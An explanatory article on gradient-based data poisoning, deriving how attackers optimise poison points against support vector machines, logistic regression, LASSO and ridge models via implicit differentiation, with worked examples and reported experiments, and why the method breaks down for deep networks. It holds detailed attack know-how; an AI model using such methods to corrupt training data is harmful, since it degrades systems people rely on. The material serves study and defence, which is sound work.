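# Gradient-Based Data Poisoning: From Support Vector Machines to Deep Networks

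## What problem does a gradient-based poisoning attack solve?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes more errors, or makes particular errors that suit the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers attacked a spam filter by putting long runs of words from legitimate mail into junk mail. After training on this mail, the filter blocked more legitimate mail.

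That trick depends on how one kind of filter works, but a gradient-based attack is more general. The attacker calculates how the trained model would respond to a small change in one training example, then changes the example in the direction that does the most harm. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) did this first for that family of models, and most later work tries to do the same for larger ones.

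### Training a model

Handwritten digits are the usual test case in this literature. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of them, has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, and researchers usually divide each pixel value by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. These 784 numbers are the image's features, and the digit it shows is its label. A training set is a list of such pairs of features and label.

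A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are written together as w. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total. Its boundary between the classes is flat. A linear classifier for telling 7s from 1s has 785 parameters. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that also converts the total into a probability.

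A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are on a set of examples. Training means looking for parameters that make the loss on the training set small. Most methods add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, and the sum of loss and penalty is the training objective, 𝓛. To lower it, one computes the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast 𝓛 rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slopes and repeats:

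w_(t+1) = w_t − η · ∂𝓛/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and the procedure runs for T steps.

A support vector machine, in its basic form, is a linear classifier trained to leave a wide gap between its boundary and the nearest examples on either side, with a penalty for each example that falls inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary. Only the nearest examples and the penalized ones, together called the support vectors, determine where the boundary lies. The training objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any point where its slope is zero in every direction is a lowest point.

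The training loss of a deep network is not shaped like a single bowl. The network passes the features through many layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Even the small digit-reading network that Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues attacked in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) has more than 450,000 parameters. Practitioners also often stop training deep networks well before the slopes of the loss reach zero.

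### What the attacker wants

Poisoning happens before or during training, and the attacker leaves the test inputs alone. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input after training, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph until the model misclassifies it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later gives the model inputs that contain the same pattern. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, treats backdoor attacks as an intermediate case between poisoning and evasion. The paper itself studies attacks on a target image chosen in advance.

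An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error on ordinary test data. It is also called an availability attack, because enough errors make a model such as a spam filter unusable. A targeted attack aims to change the output only on chosen examples, without other noticeable effects. For problems with more than two classes, Muñoz-González and colleagues also distinguished attacks that cause any kind of error from error-specific attacks, which aim for a particular confusion, such as reading 8s as 3s. An error-specific attack can be targeted or indiscriminate, because the choice of error is separate from the choice of inputs.

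The attacker expresses each goal as a number to maximize or minimize. In the indiscriminate case, the attacker tries to maximize L, the trained model's loss on clean validation data, which are examples the attacker has set aside and not tampered with. In the example of the 8s and 3s, the attacker relabels the validation 8s as 3s and tries to minimize the loss on those false labels.

### What the attacker knows and controls

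Most studies start with an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its objective, and the trained parameters. Biggio and colleagues called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but assumed it to analyse the worst case. NIST gives the same reason for studying such "white-box" attackers. A defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge should also work against one who knows less.

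An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can use a substitute. If the training data are secret, data from a similar source may work. If the algorithm is unknown, the attacker trains a surrogate model, computes the poison for that, and hopes that it also harms the victim's model. The mathematics stays the same, but the attacker now optimises damage to the surrogate, and how much of that damage transfers to the victim has to be tested experimentally. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), a paper on poisoning linear classifiers, cites earlier findings that the damage can be high when the surrogate and target are of similar complexity. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm may still be unable to solve the optimisation problem for it, and so may attack a simpler surrogate instead.

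Control over the data comes in degrees.

- **Labels.** Biggio and colleagues and Muñoz-González and colleagues let the attacker choose the poison point's label once, at the start, and then hold it fixed while the pixels change. Often the attacker has no say in the label at all. Anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but antivirus software decides what to call it. A clean-label attack works under that restriction, with poison points whose labels a human would accept as correct.

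- **Pixel values.** Every feature has to stay between 0 and 1. This keeps the poison point a valid image, and it also keeps the problem finite: against a linear support vector machine, Biggio and colleagues found the error surface unbounded, so that their search on two-dimensional toy data ran to the corner of the permitted box and stopped there. The limit does not make a poison point inconspicuous. For that the attacker needs a tighter one, on the distance from the original image.

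- **Share of the data.** With n clean examples and n_p poison points the poisoned share is n_p/(n + n_p). One point among 100 clean ones is about 1%.

Researchers disagree about how much of the training set an attacker can realistically poison. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) object to attacks that alter a high fraction of it, because a single attacker rarely controls much of the data gathered from the web or from many contributors. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue that high fractions are realistic for industrial sensors. A plant tends to buy its sensors from a few suppliers, the devices share vulnerabilities, and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with little extra effort. Both arguments seem right for the kind of data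 they address, so a result at 30% poison may be alarming for a factory but irrelevant to an image collection.

The crudest use of these powers is label flipping, in which the attacker gives ordinary training examples wrong labels. If there are two classes, the attacker switches the label, and if there are more, the attacker picks another at random. This takes no gradient and no knowledge of the model, though NIST notes that it may need a large share of the data to do much damage. Choosing which examples to flip can help, but Cinà and colleagues report from earlier work that finding the best set is computationally intractable in general. Random flips therefore serve as the baseline for more elaborate attacks. The gradient-based attacks of 2012 and 2017 both start with a copy of a training example under a flipped label, so any damage they do beyond that first step comes from the gradient.

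### A training problem inside the attacker's problem

Write D_tr for the clean training data, D_val for the attacker's clean validation data, and (x_c, y_c) for a single poison point with its fixed label. The attacker wants to

maximise L(D_val, ŵ) over the permitted values of x_c,

where ŵ is the w that minimises 𝓛(D_tr ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}, w).

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The inner problem is ordinary training by a victim who does not know that x_c is malicious. The attacker solves the outer problem, and can influence the parameters only through the data. If there are several poison points, the attacker can optimise them one at a time, in small batches or all together. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), another survey, treats nearly the whole field as attempts to solve this problem, and counts methods that do not tackle it directly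 as heuristics for it.

At the inner level the victim minimises loss, while at the outer level the attacker maximises loss on data from the same source. The outer problem is not convex, even when the inner one is. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied close to the easiest case: logistic regression with a penalty that guarantees a unique ŵ, a fixed number of poison points, fixed labels and features between 0 and 1. (Their attacker maximises the loss on the clean training data, without a separate validation set.) Attacks from local optimisation degraded the classifier on most of their eight datasets, but proving that a given attack is the best possible one remained difficult.

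A gradient method finds a good local solution, which may not be the best possible poison. The damage measured in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and a model may survive only because the search was poor. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe a full-knowledge attack as showing the upper bound on the damage that a system may suffer, but it would do so only if the attacker found the best poison.

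### Why the attacker needs a gradient

One could try to solve the bilevel problem by guessing candidates for x_c, adding each one to the data, training the model, and measuring L. Each candidate requires a full training run, because ŵ can only be found by training. Biggio and colleagues illustrated this on their toy data by training a support vector machine for each position of the poison point in a square and colouring the square by the resulting error. A grid of 100 positions a side takes 10,000 runs, which is manageable for a tiny model. But for images, even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 candidates, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros.

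A more informed search would start from one image, change each pixel slightly in turn, retrain after each change, and see which changes help the attack. For a 784-pixel image, finding the direction of a single step takes 784 training runs. That is about 13 minutes if each run takes a second, and more than a month if each takes an hour.

Calculus offers a way to get all 784 slopes after one training run. The poison point affects L by moving the parameters, and the parameters then affect the loss, so the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

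∂L/∂x_c = (∂ŵ/∂x_c)ᵀ · ∂L/∂ŵ

The first factor is the sensitivity of the trained parameters to the poison point, and the second is the slope of the validation loss with respect to those parameters. Researchers call their product a metagradient, a hypergradient or a back-gradient. An extra term appears when x_c enters L directly, as it can in a support vector machine with a curved boundary, where the poison point may become part of the model's formula.

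A model with one parameter illustrates both factors. Suppose that training sets w to the average of ten numbers, nine of them clean with an average of 0.4 and the tenth a poison point x_c at 0.9. Then ŵ = 0.45. The attacker's loss is the squared distance between ŵ and 0.4, so its slope with respect to ŵ is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. Moving one number out of ten moves the average a tenth as far, so the sensitivity is also 0.1, and the product is 0.01. Because the product is positive, the attacker raises x_c until it reaches the limit of 1, where ŵ = 0.46 and the loss is 0.0036. An attacker who started at 0.3 would find a negative slope, lower x_c to 0, and end at a local maximum with a loss of 0.0016, less than half as large.

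For a real model, the attacker runs the same loop. They train on the data with the current poison point, compute the gradient, move x_c a small step along it, and reset any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. They repeat this until L rises by less than some small amount. Each step requires one training run plus the gradient computation.

The second factor takes little computation because it is the same kind of gradient that training uses at every step, evaluated on the validation data. The first factor is harder to compute because, outside toy cases, there is no formula for ŵ as a function of x_c, only a training procedure that produces ŵ from data containing x_c. It is also a large matrix, with a row for every parameter and a column for every pixel. For the linear digit classifier it is 785 × 784, or about 615,000 entries, and for the small network of 2017 it has more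 than 350 million. The attacker needs only the product of this matrix with the second factor, not the individual entries, and methods for larger models make use of this. For support vector machines and linear models, the first factor can be derived from equations that hold at the end of training. For deep networks, attackers have differentiated through the training steps, used approximations, or trained a second network to produce poison points, which avoids solving a new optimisation problem for each one.

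## How do attacks on support vector machines and linear models find their gradient?

For a convex model, the gradient of the training objective with respect to the parameters is zero at the trained parameters ŵ. The attacker can use this condition to find the sensitivity ∂ŵ/∂x_c. Shifting the poison point slightly changes the objective and moves its minimum. The gradient must also be zero at the new minimum, which determines how far the parameters move.

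### Implicit differentiation

For a model without constraints, the equation is

∂𝓛/∂w = 0 at w = ŵ.

This is the stationarity condition, the simplest case of what optimisation textbooks call the KKT conditions, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. The left-hand side depends on the poison point in two ways: directly, because x_c is one of the training examples, and indirectly, because ŵ responds to it. The total has to stay at zero while x_c moves, so the two effects cancel:

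∂²𝓛/∂w∂x_c + H · ∂ŵ/∂x_c = 0

H is the Hessian, the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to the parameters. It describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The other matrix, the mixed second derivative, describes how much the slopes would change if the poison point moved and the parameters stayed where they were. Solving for the sensitivity gives

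∂ŵ/∂x_c = −H⁻¹ · ∂²𝓛/∂w∂x_c

and putting this into the chain rule gives the attacker's gradient:

∂L/∂x_c = −(∂²𝓛/∂w∂x_c)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∂L/∂ŵ

Attacks on support vector machines and linear models find their gradient by implicit differentiation. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this as the common basis of the attacks before theirs, all of which targeted models with convex objectives.

An example with one parameter, w, illustrates the calculation. Let the training objective be 𝓛 = ½(w − 1)² + ½(w − x_c)², which pulls w towards a clean value of 1 and towards the poison point x_c. Let the attacker's loss be L = ½(w − 1)², and let x_c = 3. The slope of the training objective is (w − 1) + (w − 3), which is zero at ŵ = 2. The Hessian is 2 and the mixed second derivative is −1, so the sensitivity of ŵ to x_c is −(½)(−1) = ½. The slope of the attacker's loss at ŵ is 2 − 1 = 1. Multiplying this slope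 by the sensitivity gives the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to x_c, which is 0.5.

This model is simple enough to check the answer by differentiating the loss directly. Substituting ŵ = (1 + x_c)/2 gives L = (x_c − 1)²/8, whose derivative at x_c = 3 is also 2/4 = 0.5. Retraining with x_c = 3.1 moves the parameter to 2.05 and raises the loss from 0.5 to about 0.551. This increase of about 0.051 is close to the 0.05 that the gradient predicts for a step of 0.1.

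The formula requires training to have reached the minimum and the Hessian to be invertible. If the objective were flat in some direction, the minimum would not be unique and its movement would be undefined. A penalty on large weights removes this problem. Costa and colleagues show that a penalty of λ‖w‖² gives the logistic regression objective a curvature of at least 2λ in every direction, whatever the data. Solving the linear system is then routine for a few hundred parameters, although the computation required grows steeply with p.

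Logistic regression also shows what makes a poison point influential. Write m_c for the probability of class 1 that the trained model gives to the poison point, and y_c for its label, 0 or 1. The mixed second derivative is

(m_c − y_c) · I + m_c(1 − m_c) · x_c wᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. If the label is 0 and the model gives the point a probability of 0.9, the first coefficient is 0.9 and the second is 0.09. If the model gives it 0.01, both are about 0.01, and moving the point changes almost nothing. A poison point has a grip on the model only while the model fits it badly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the full gradient for an attacker who maximises the validation loss of logistic regression.

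### Dual variables and the three sets of points

A support vector machine does not fit this template directly. Write its output as f(x) = wᵀx + b, with labels of −1 and +1. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i))

where C sets the price of violating the margin. The second part is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point that lies safely on its own side and rises in a straight line otherwise, so it has a kink and no useful second derivative. Biggio and colleagues therefore worked with an equivalent form of the problem, the dual, in which each training point has a number of its own.

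That number is the dual variable α_i. It lies between 0 and C and measures how hard point i pushes on the boundary. The trained weights are a weighted sum of the training points, w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, and the two classes push equally hard: Σ α_i y_i = 0. Let g_i = y_i f(x_i) − 1, which is the distance by which a point clears the margin, up to scale. The KKT conditions then sort every training point into one of three sets:

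| Set | Position | Dual variable | Response to a very small change in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | Beyond the margin, on the correct side (g_i > 0) | 0 | Stays at 0 |
| Margin points | Exactly on the margin (g_i = 0) | Between 0 and C | Adjusts |
| Error points | Inside the margin or on the wrong side (g_i < 0) | C | Stays at C |

The last column makes the attack tractable. When the poison point moves a very small distance, only the dual variables of the margin points and the constant b can change. With s margin points, this gives s + 1 unknowns and s + 1 equations that must continue to hold: g_i = 0 for each margin point, and the balance between the classes.

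### The gradient for a support vector machine

Let K_ij be the dot product of points i and j, and let Q_ij = y_i y_j K_ij. The margin condition for point i becomes

g_i = Σ_j Q_ij α_j + y_i b − 1 = 0

Take a poison point that is an error point, as a wrongly labelled image usually is at the start. Moving it changes its dot products with the margin points. Differentiating both conditions with respect to one feature of x_c gives

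Q_ss · ∂α_s + y_s · ∂b + α_c · ∂Q_sc = 0

y_sᵀ · ∂α_s = 0

The subscript s picks out the margin points and c the poison point. In the upper equation, the last term is the disturbance that the attacker causes, and the other two are the adjustments that restore the margin conditions. If Q_ss has an inverse, the solution is

∂b = −(α_c/ζ) · vᵀ ∂Q_sc

∂α_s = −α_c · Q_ss⁻¹ ∂Q_sc − v · ∂b

with v = Q_ss⁻¹ y_s and ζ = y_sᵀ v. The size of this system depends on the number of margin points and not on the number of pixels. The matrix is also the same for every pixel, so the attacker inverts it once and reuses it for all 784. (If the poison point itself lies on the margin, its own margin condition contains x_c in every term, and the system needs extra entries.)

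The attacker's loss is the hinge loss summed over the validation points. A validation point k that clears the margin contributes nothing, and each of the others contributes −g_k. Its gradient is therefore

∂L/∂x_c = −Σ_k (α_c · ∂Q_kc + Q_ks · ∂α_s + y_k · ∂b)

where the sum runs over validation points with g_k < 0. The first term is the direct effect: the poison point is part of the weighted sum that makes up w, so moving it moves w. The other two are the indirect effect of the margin points and b readjusting. The formula printed in 2012 lacks the leading minus sign, which the definition of the loss requires. Demontis and colleagues give a compact version with the correct sign.

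An example with four training points and C = 1 shows both effects. The clean points are (−1, 0) with label −1, and (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) with label +1. The poison point is at (0.5, q) with label −1, and the attacker has one validation point, (1, 1), with label +1. For any q between 0 and about 1.22, training gives w = (1, −q) and b = 0. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) lie on the margin with dual variables of ½, while (0.5, 0) and the poison point are error points with dual variables of 1. The output at the validation point is 1 − q, so its hinge loss is q.

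With the poison point at q = 1, the direct part of the gradient is (1, 1), which on its own would move the point up and to the right. The indirect part is (−1, 0), because when the point moves right, the dual variables of the two margin points grow at half that speed and exactly cancel the effect on w. The full gradient is therefore (0, 1), so the attacker should move the poison point straight up, which tilts the boundary and raises the loss.

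### Steps, retraining and kernels

Each time they retrain the model, Biggio and colleagues scale the gradient to length 1 and move the poison point the same small distance.

They kept the distance fixed to limit computation. Gradient methods often try several step lengths and keep the best, but here each trial means solving the training problem again, which can take a lot of computation after a large move. After a small move, the new solution is close to the old one, and an existing technique for incremental training of support vector machines can update the old solution without starting again. Demontis and colleagues searched for the best step length, with up to 20 trials a step, to reduce the total number of steps. Their attacks typically converged after about a hundred steps.

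The training points enter the gradient only through the dot products K_ij, and this extends the attack to curved boundaries. A kernel is a function that replaces the dot product and has the same effect as first mapping the points into a space with more dimensions, where a flat boundary corresponds to a curved one in the original space. The attacker only has to replace the derivative of K:

- for the linear kernel, x_i · x_c, the derivative with respect to x_c is x_i;
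- for the polynomial kernel, (x_i · x_c + R)^d, it is d(x_i · x_c + R)^(d−1) · x_i;
- for the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x_i − x_c‖²), it is 2γ K_ic (x_i − x_c).

The result is a direction in the original features, such as pixels. Earlier attacks on kernel methods constructed their points in the mapped space, and an attacker has no practical way to submit such a point. The choice of kernel also affects how far it is useful to move a poison point. With the RBF kernel, the derivative becomes nearly zero when the point is far from all the others, but this does not happen with the linear kernel, which is why that search moved the point to the edge of its permitted box.

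### Where the calculation is fragile

The derivation assumes that no point changes set, which holds only for small enough moves. The limit is hard to work out in advance. In the four-point example, the poison point reaches the margin at q = √1.5, or about 1.22. From there up to about 2.12, the trained weights are (1, −1.5/q) and the validation loss is 1.5/q, which falls as the point rises. The loss falls because the tilted boundary now gives the poison point its full margin, and a smaller dual variable is enough to keep it there. An attacker at q = 1 who followed the gradient for a step of length 1 would expect the loss to rise from 1 to 2, but after retraining it would be 0.75.

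The gradient does not exist at q = 1.22, because the slope is 1 just below that point and −1 just above it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, studied such kinks in models for intelligent transport systems, whose training problems often include physical limits as constraints. At the point where a constraint starts or stops being active, the trained solution still changes continuously with the data but is not differentiable. They use the semi-derivative instead, which is the slope in one chosen direction. For example, the function x + 2|x| has no gradient at zero, but it rises at a rate of 3 to the right and 1 to the left, so an attacker who wants to maximise it should go right. For a trained model, finding each semi-derivative requires solving a small auxiliary optimisation problem.

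The paper tests this on a support vector machine that predicts from a vehicle's sideways speed and headway whether it will change lanes. The attacker wanted the two features to have equal weights, which were −7.64 and −13.34 before the attack. The semi-derivative method reached that goal after slightly altering four data points, while the gradient method moved more slowly and stopped after a few iterations. The paper also proves convergence, but only under the demanding assumption that the attacker's objective is strongly convex in the data. The objective in Biggio and colleagues' attack contains products such as Q_kc · α_c, in which both factors depend on x_c, and it is not convex, so the result depends on where the attack starts.

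The starting point also matters because the gradient can vanish. Every term in it is proportional to α_c, which is zero for a reserve point, one that the model classifies correctly and beyond the margin. If the poison point becomes a reserve point, it stops affecting the model, and the gradient is exactly zero and gives no direction for moving the point back. Biggio and colleagues recommend starting well inside the region where the chosen label is wrong, or at least far enough from its edge that the point remains a support vector as it moves.

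### One poison point among a hundred digits

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, where the classifier had to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. For each pair they drew 100 training images and 500 validation images at random, and measured the final error on about 2,000 test images per digit. The support vector machine had a linear kernel and C = 1.

In the runs shown, a single poison point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The final error was much higher than at the first iteration, when only the label had been flipped. The images also changed recognisably. A 7 labelled as a 1 lost the slant of its lower stroke, a 9 labelled as an 8 grew a rounder lower half, and a 4 labelled as a 0 gained a ring of noise around it.

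These runs were favourable. In a later chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain that they ran the single-point attack from five starting points and kept the best result. When they averaged over many runs without restarts, the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error, and results varied widely between runs. An attacker with full knowledge can restart as often as they like and compare the results on validation data, so the best of five is a fair measure of what such an attacker can do, though it overstates what a typical single run achieves. The training sets were also small, and one image in a set of 100 has far more influence than one in MNIST's full training set of 60,000.

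Digit images are also convenient for the attacker because any optimised list of pixel values is an image they could submit. For spam, the attacker would have to write a message whose features match the optimised values, a problem Biggio and colleagues left open.

### Steering a convex model towards a chosen target

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, generalized the calculation to convex learners, including those with constraints. They collect the equalities in the KKT conditions into one system whose unknowns are the model's parameters and a multiplier for each constraint. By the implicit function theorem, the derivative of the unknowns with respect to the data is minus the inverse of the system's derivative with respect to the unknowns, times the system's derivative with respect to the data. Without constraints, this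 reduces to the formula with the Hessian. The theorem applies where the system is smooth and this inverse exists. The attacker must also be able to change the data continuously, so the method does not cover label flips.

Mei and Zhu's attacker picks target parameters w* rather than maximising error, and minimises the distance between the trained parameters and w*, plus a penalty on the total change to the data. The attacker may edit every training example, which gives more control than inserting a few poison points, but each edit adds to the penalty. They call the size of the change the attacker's effort.

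They tried this on three models. The first was a support vector machine trained on 1,600 wines with 11 measured properties, where the attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only property that matters for quality. The optimised attack reached the target with an effort of 370, against 515 for a simple baseline that moved each wine to the nearest position consistent with the target. The second was a logistic-regression spam filter trained on 4,601 emails, and the attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit". Setting that word's frequency to zero in every email achieves this with an effort of 390. The optimised attack needed 232. It lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer indicated either.

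The third was ordinary linear regression on the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000. The clean data show a decline of about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by altering the records. Linear regression has an explicit solution, so the best attack can also be computed directly, without iteration. Its form depends on how one measures effort. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack shifts the records a little across the whole century. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack makes one large change to the last record, where a change affects the slope most, and leaves the rest alone. The second attack would be easy to spot on a graph, so an effort measure that looks reasonable may be a poor guide to what a human inspector would notice.

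For the support vector machine, Mei and Zhu simplified the sensitivity by holding the dual variables fixed, which keeps the direct effect but leaves out how the margin points readjust. In the four-point example, this approximation would predict that moving the poison point to the right changes w, but the margin points cancel the change. The wine experiment suggests that an approximate direction can be good enough when the attacker retrains after every step and can edit all the data.

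### LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net

*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) applies implicit differentiation to three linear models that differ only in their penalty on the weights. Each minimises the average squared error plus λ times the penalty. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which shrinks them all. LASSO penalises their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero, so the model in effect selects a subset of the features. The elastic net uses a mixture of the two penalties.

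For ridge regression, the general formula applies directly, and the Hessian consists of averages of products of features, plus λ. The LASSO penalty has a kink at zero, where its slope could be any number between −1 and 1, and trying every possible slope would take an attacker a very long time. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the stationarity condition determines this slope, because at the minimum it must exactly balance the slope of the squared error, which the attacker can compute. With that value fixed, they solve a linear system of the same form for all three models. A LASSO model's response is smooth only while its set of non-zero weights stays the same, just as a support vector machine's response is smooth only while its sets stay the same.

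These attacks adjust multiple poison points one at a time and cycle through the set repeatedly, so earlier points can move again after later ones are in place. Each retraining starts from the previous solution. If features can take only certain values, such as whole-number counts, the attacker cannot follow the gradient exactly. Xiao and colleagues suggest changing the features with the largest slopes one at a time and keeping the change that does the most harm.

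They tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files that used counts of 114 keywords. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and added up to 75 poison points, or 20% of the resulting training set. With 75 poison points, LASSO's error rose from about 2% to about 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better, and random label flips did much less damage to all three. An attacker with only a separate sample of 300 files from the same source did about as well as one with the real training data.

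The effect on feature selection appeared much earlier. Xiao and colleagues compared the features chosen with and without poison, using an index that is 1 when the choices are identical and about 0 when they overlap no more than chance would predict. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's index was already close to zero. Anyone who uses LASSO to find informative features can therefore get a worthless list while the error rate still looks tolerable. Ridge regression was the most stable. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it spreads its weights over more features, so each training point has less influence on the ranking.

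The researchers limited the damage by capping each keyword count at 20 before training. They note that without a cap, an attacker could add unlimited keywords and influence the model at will. As with the linear support vector machine, the measured damage depends partly on the size of the box of permitted feature values.

### Using the conditions without following a gradient

An attacker can also give the stationarity condition to a general-purpose solver as a constraint, instead of differentiating it, and solve for the poison points and the trained parameters together. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) does this for the numerical features in its attack. The condition is simple for ridge regression, but once the poison points become variables it contains products of up to three unknowns, which makes the combined problem hard. Categorical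 features add yes-or-no decisions, which have no gradient. According to Costa and colleagues, only toy versions of this problem could be solved to a proven optimum, and the paper uses a heuristic for the rest.

Costa and colleagues used a solver in the same way against logistic regression. The attacker could not choose the poison points' labels, which alternated between the two classes. Adding poison points equal to 5% of the clean training set lowered average accuracy by 0.26 on Spambase, an email dataset, and by 0.13 on banknote measurements, but by only 0.014 on breast-cancer biopsies. At 20%, the drop on banknotes reached 0.29. On Spambase, the drop barely changed between 5% and 20%, although the attacker's loss kept rising. The loss can rise without more errors because it also increases when the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction.

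The paper offers possible reasons for the differences between datasets, such as how confidently the clean model classifies its points, but does not test them. It does show that such attacks are fast. On seven of the eight datasets, the attack took less than a second on average, including five random starts, and on Spambase it took between 8 and 68 seconds. The largest of these models had 58 parameters.

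## Why does the same calculation break down for deep networks?

The formula for convex models contains H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian at the trained parameters. The most obvious difficulty for a deep network is that this matrix is too large to store, but that is also the easiest to get around. More computing power helps little with three other problems, because they affect whether the formula describes the victim's training at all. Practitioners stop training before the gradient reaches zero, the same data can lead to many different trained networks, and the Hessian may have no usable inverse.

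### The size of the Hessian

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. The linear digit classifier has 785 parameters, so its Hessian has about 616,000 entries and takes up 2.5 megabytes at four bytes each. The network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 2 × 10¹¹ entries and takes up 810 gigabytes. Inverting it would take roughly 10¹⁷ operations, and the attacker would have to repeat this every time they moved the poison point.

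But the attacker only needs the product of the inverse with one vector, ∂L/∂ŵ. Call this product v. It is the solution of

H v = ∂L/∂ŵ

and the attacker's gradient is then −(∂²𝓛/∂w∂x_c)ᵀ v. Conjugate gradients is a standard method for solving such a system step by step. It searches for the lowest point of

½ vᵀHv − vᵀ ∂L/∂ŵ

because the slope of this expression is zero exactly where the equation holds. Each iteration picks a direction that does not undo the progress made along earlier ones, and multiplies H by that direction once.

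That multiplication is a Hessian-vector product, and it does not require the matrix. Hz is the rate at which the training gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction z, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

Hz ≈ (gradient at ŵ + hz − gradient at ŵ) / h, for a small number h.

Automatic differentiation can also compute the product exactly, in about the time one gradient takes. The same method works for the mixed second derivative. The attacker now stores a few vectors of length p, each taking 1.8 megabytes for the network above.

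In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradients can need as many as p iterations. It usually gets close much sooner, but the speed depends on how much the curvature varies between directions. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, measured this on linear regression with 100 random training examples. After ten iterations, the relative error in the inverse was below 0.1% for a model with 100 parameters and about 8% for one with 500. When a model has more parameters than examples, as large networks do, many directions are nearly or completely flat. The method still makes it possible to approximate a calculation that was previously impossible.

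### Training stops early

If the victim stops before the training gradient reaches zero, the implicit formula describes how a minimum that the model never reached would move.

The earlier one-parameter objective, ½(w − 1)² + ½(w − x_c)² with x_c = 3, has its minimum at w = 2, and the sensitivity of that minimum to x_c is 0.5. If the victim starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and stops after five steps, the parameter reaches 1.34 and its actual sensitivity to x_c is 0.34. The implicit formula still gives 0.5 because the curvature is the same everywhere.

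In a model with one parameter, this error changes only the size of the gradient. With many parameters it also changes the direction, because gradient descent settles quickly where the objective is steep and slowly where it is flat. Suppose that the poison exerts a constant push of size 1 in a direction where the curvature is h. After T steps the parameter has responded by

(1 − (1 − ηh)^T) / h

whereas the implicit formula gives 1/h. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the two agree where the curvature is 2. Where the curvature is 0.001, the real response is about 95 and the formula gives 1,000. The attacker would give that flat direction ten times too much weight.

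The conjugate gradient method cannot correct this, because it only solves the wrong equation more efficiently. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore considered the approach impractical for deep networks, because the attacker would have to train the network to high precision at every step of the attack. The alternative is to differentiate through the training steps actually taken. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) has since made this possible for models with billions of parameters.

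### One dataset, many trained networks

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways. A model with two parameters that matter only through their sum shows what this does to the attack. Let the training objective be

𝓛 = ½(w₁ + w₂ − x_c)²

and let x_c = 2. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 is a perfect solution. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and from (1, 0) it ends at (1.5, 0.5). If the attacker's loss depends on w₁ alone, the damage differs between these two runs, though the data are identical.

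In practice, the trained model depends on the order of the examples as well as the starting point. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict how a dataset shapes the whole distribution of models that random training can produce. It reports examples that drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing its average. An attacker who does not know the victim's random seed cannot tell which model from the distribution training will produce, and poison that works on one run may do little on the next.

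This is also why the inner problem's convexity matters, even though the attacker's outer problem is non-convex in both cases. A non-convex outer problem may leave the attacker at a mediocre local maximum, but each step can still follow a gradient. That gradient exists only if the inner problem makes ŵ a well-defined function of x_c.

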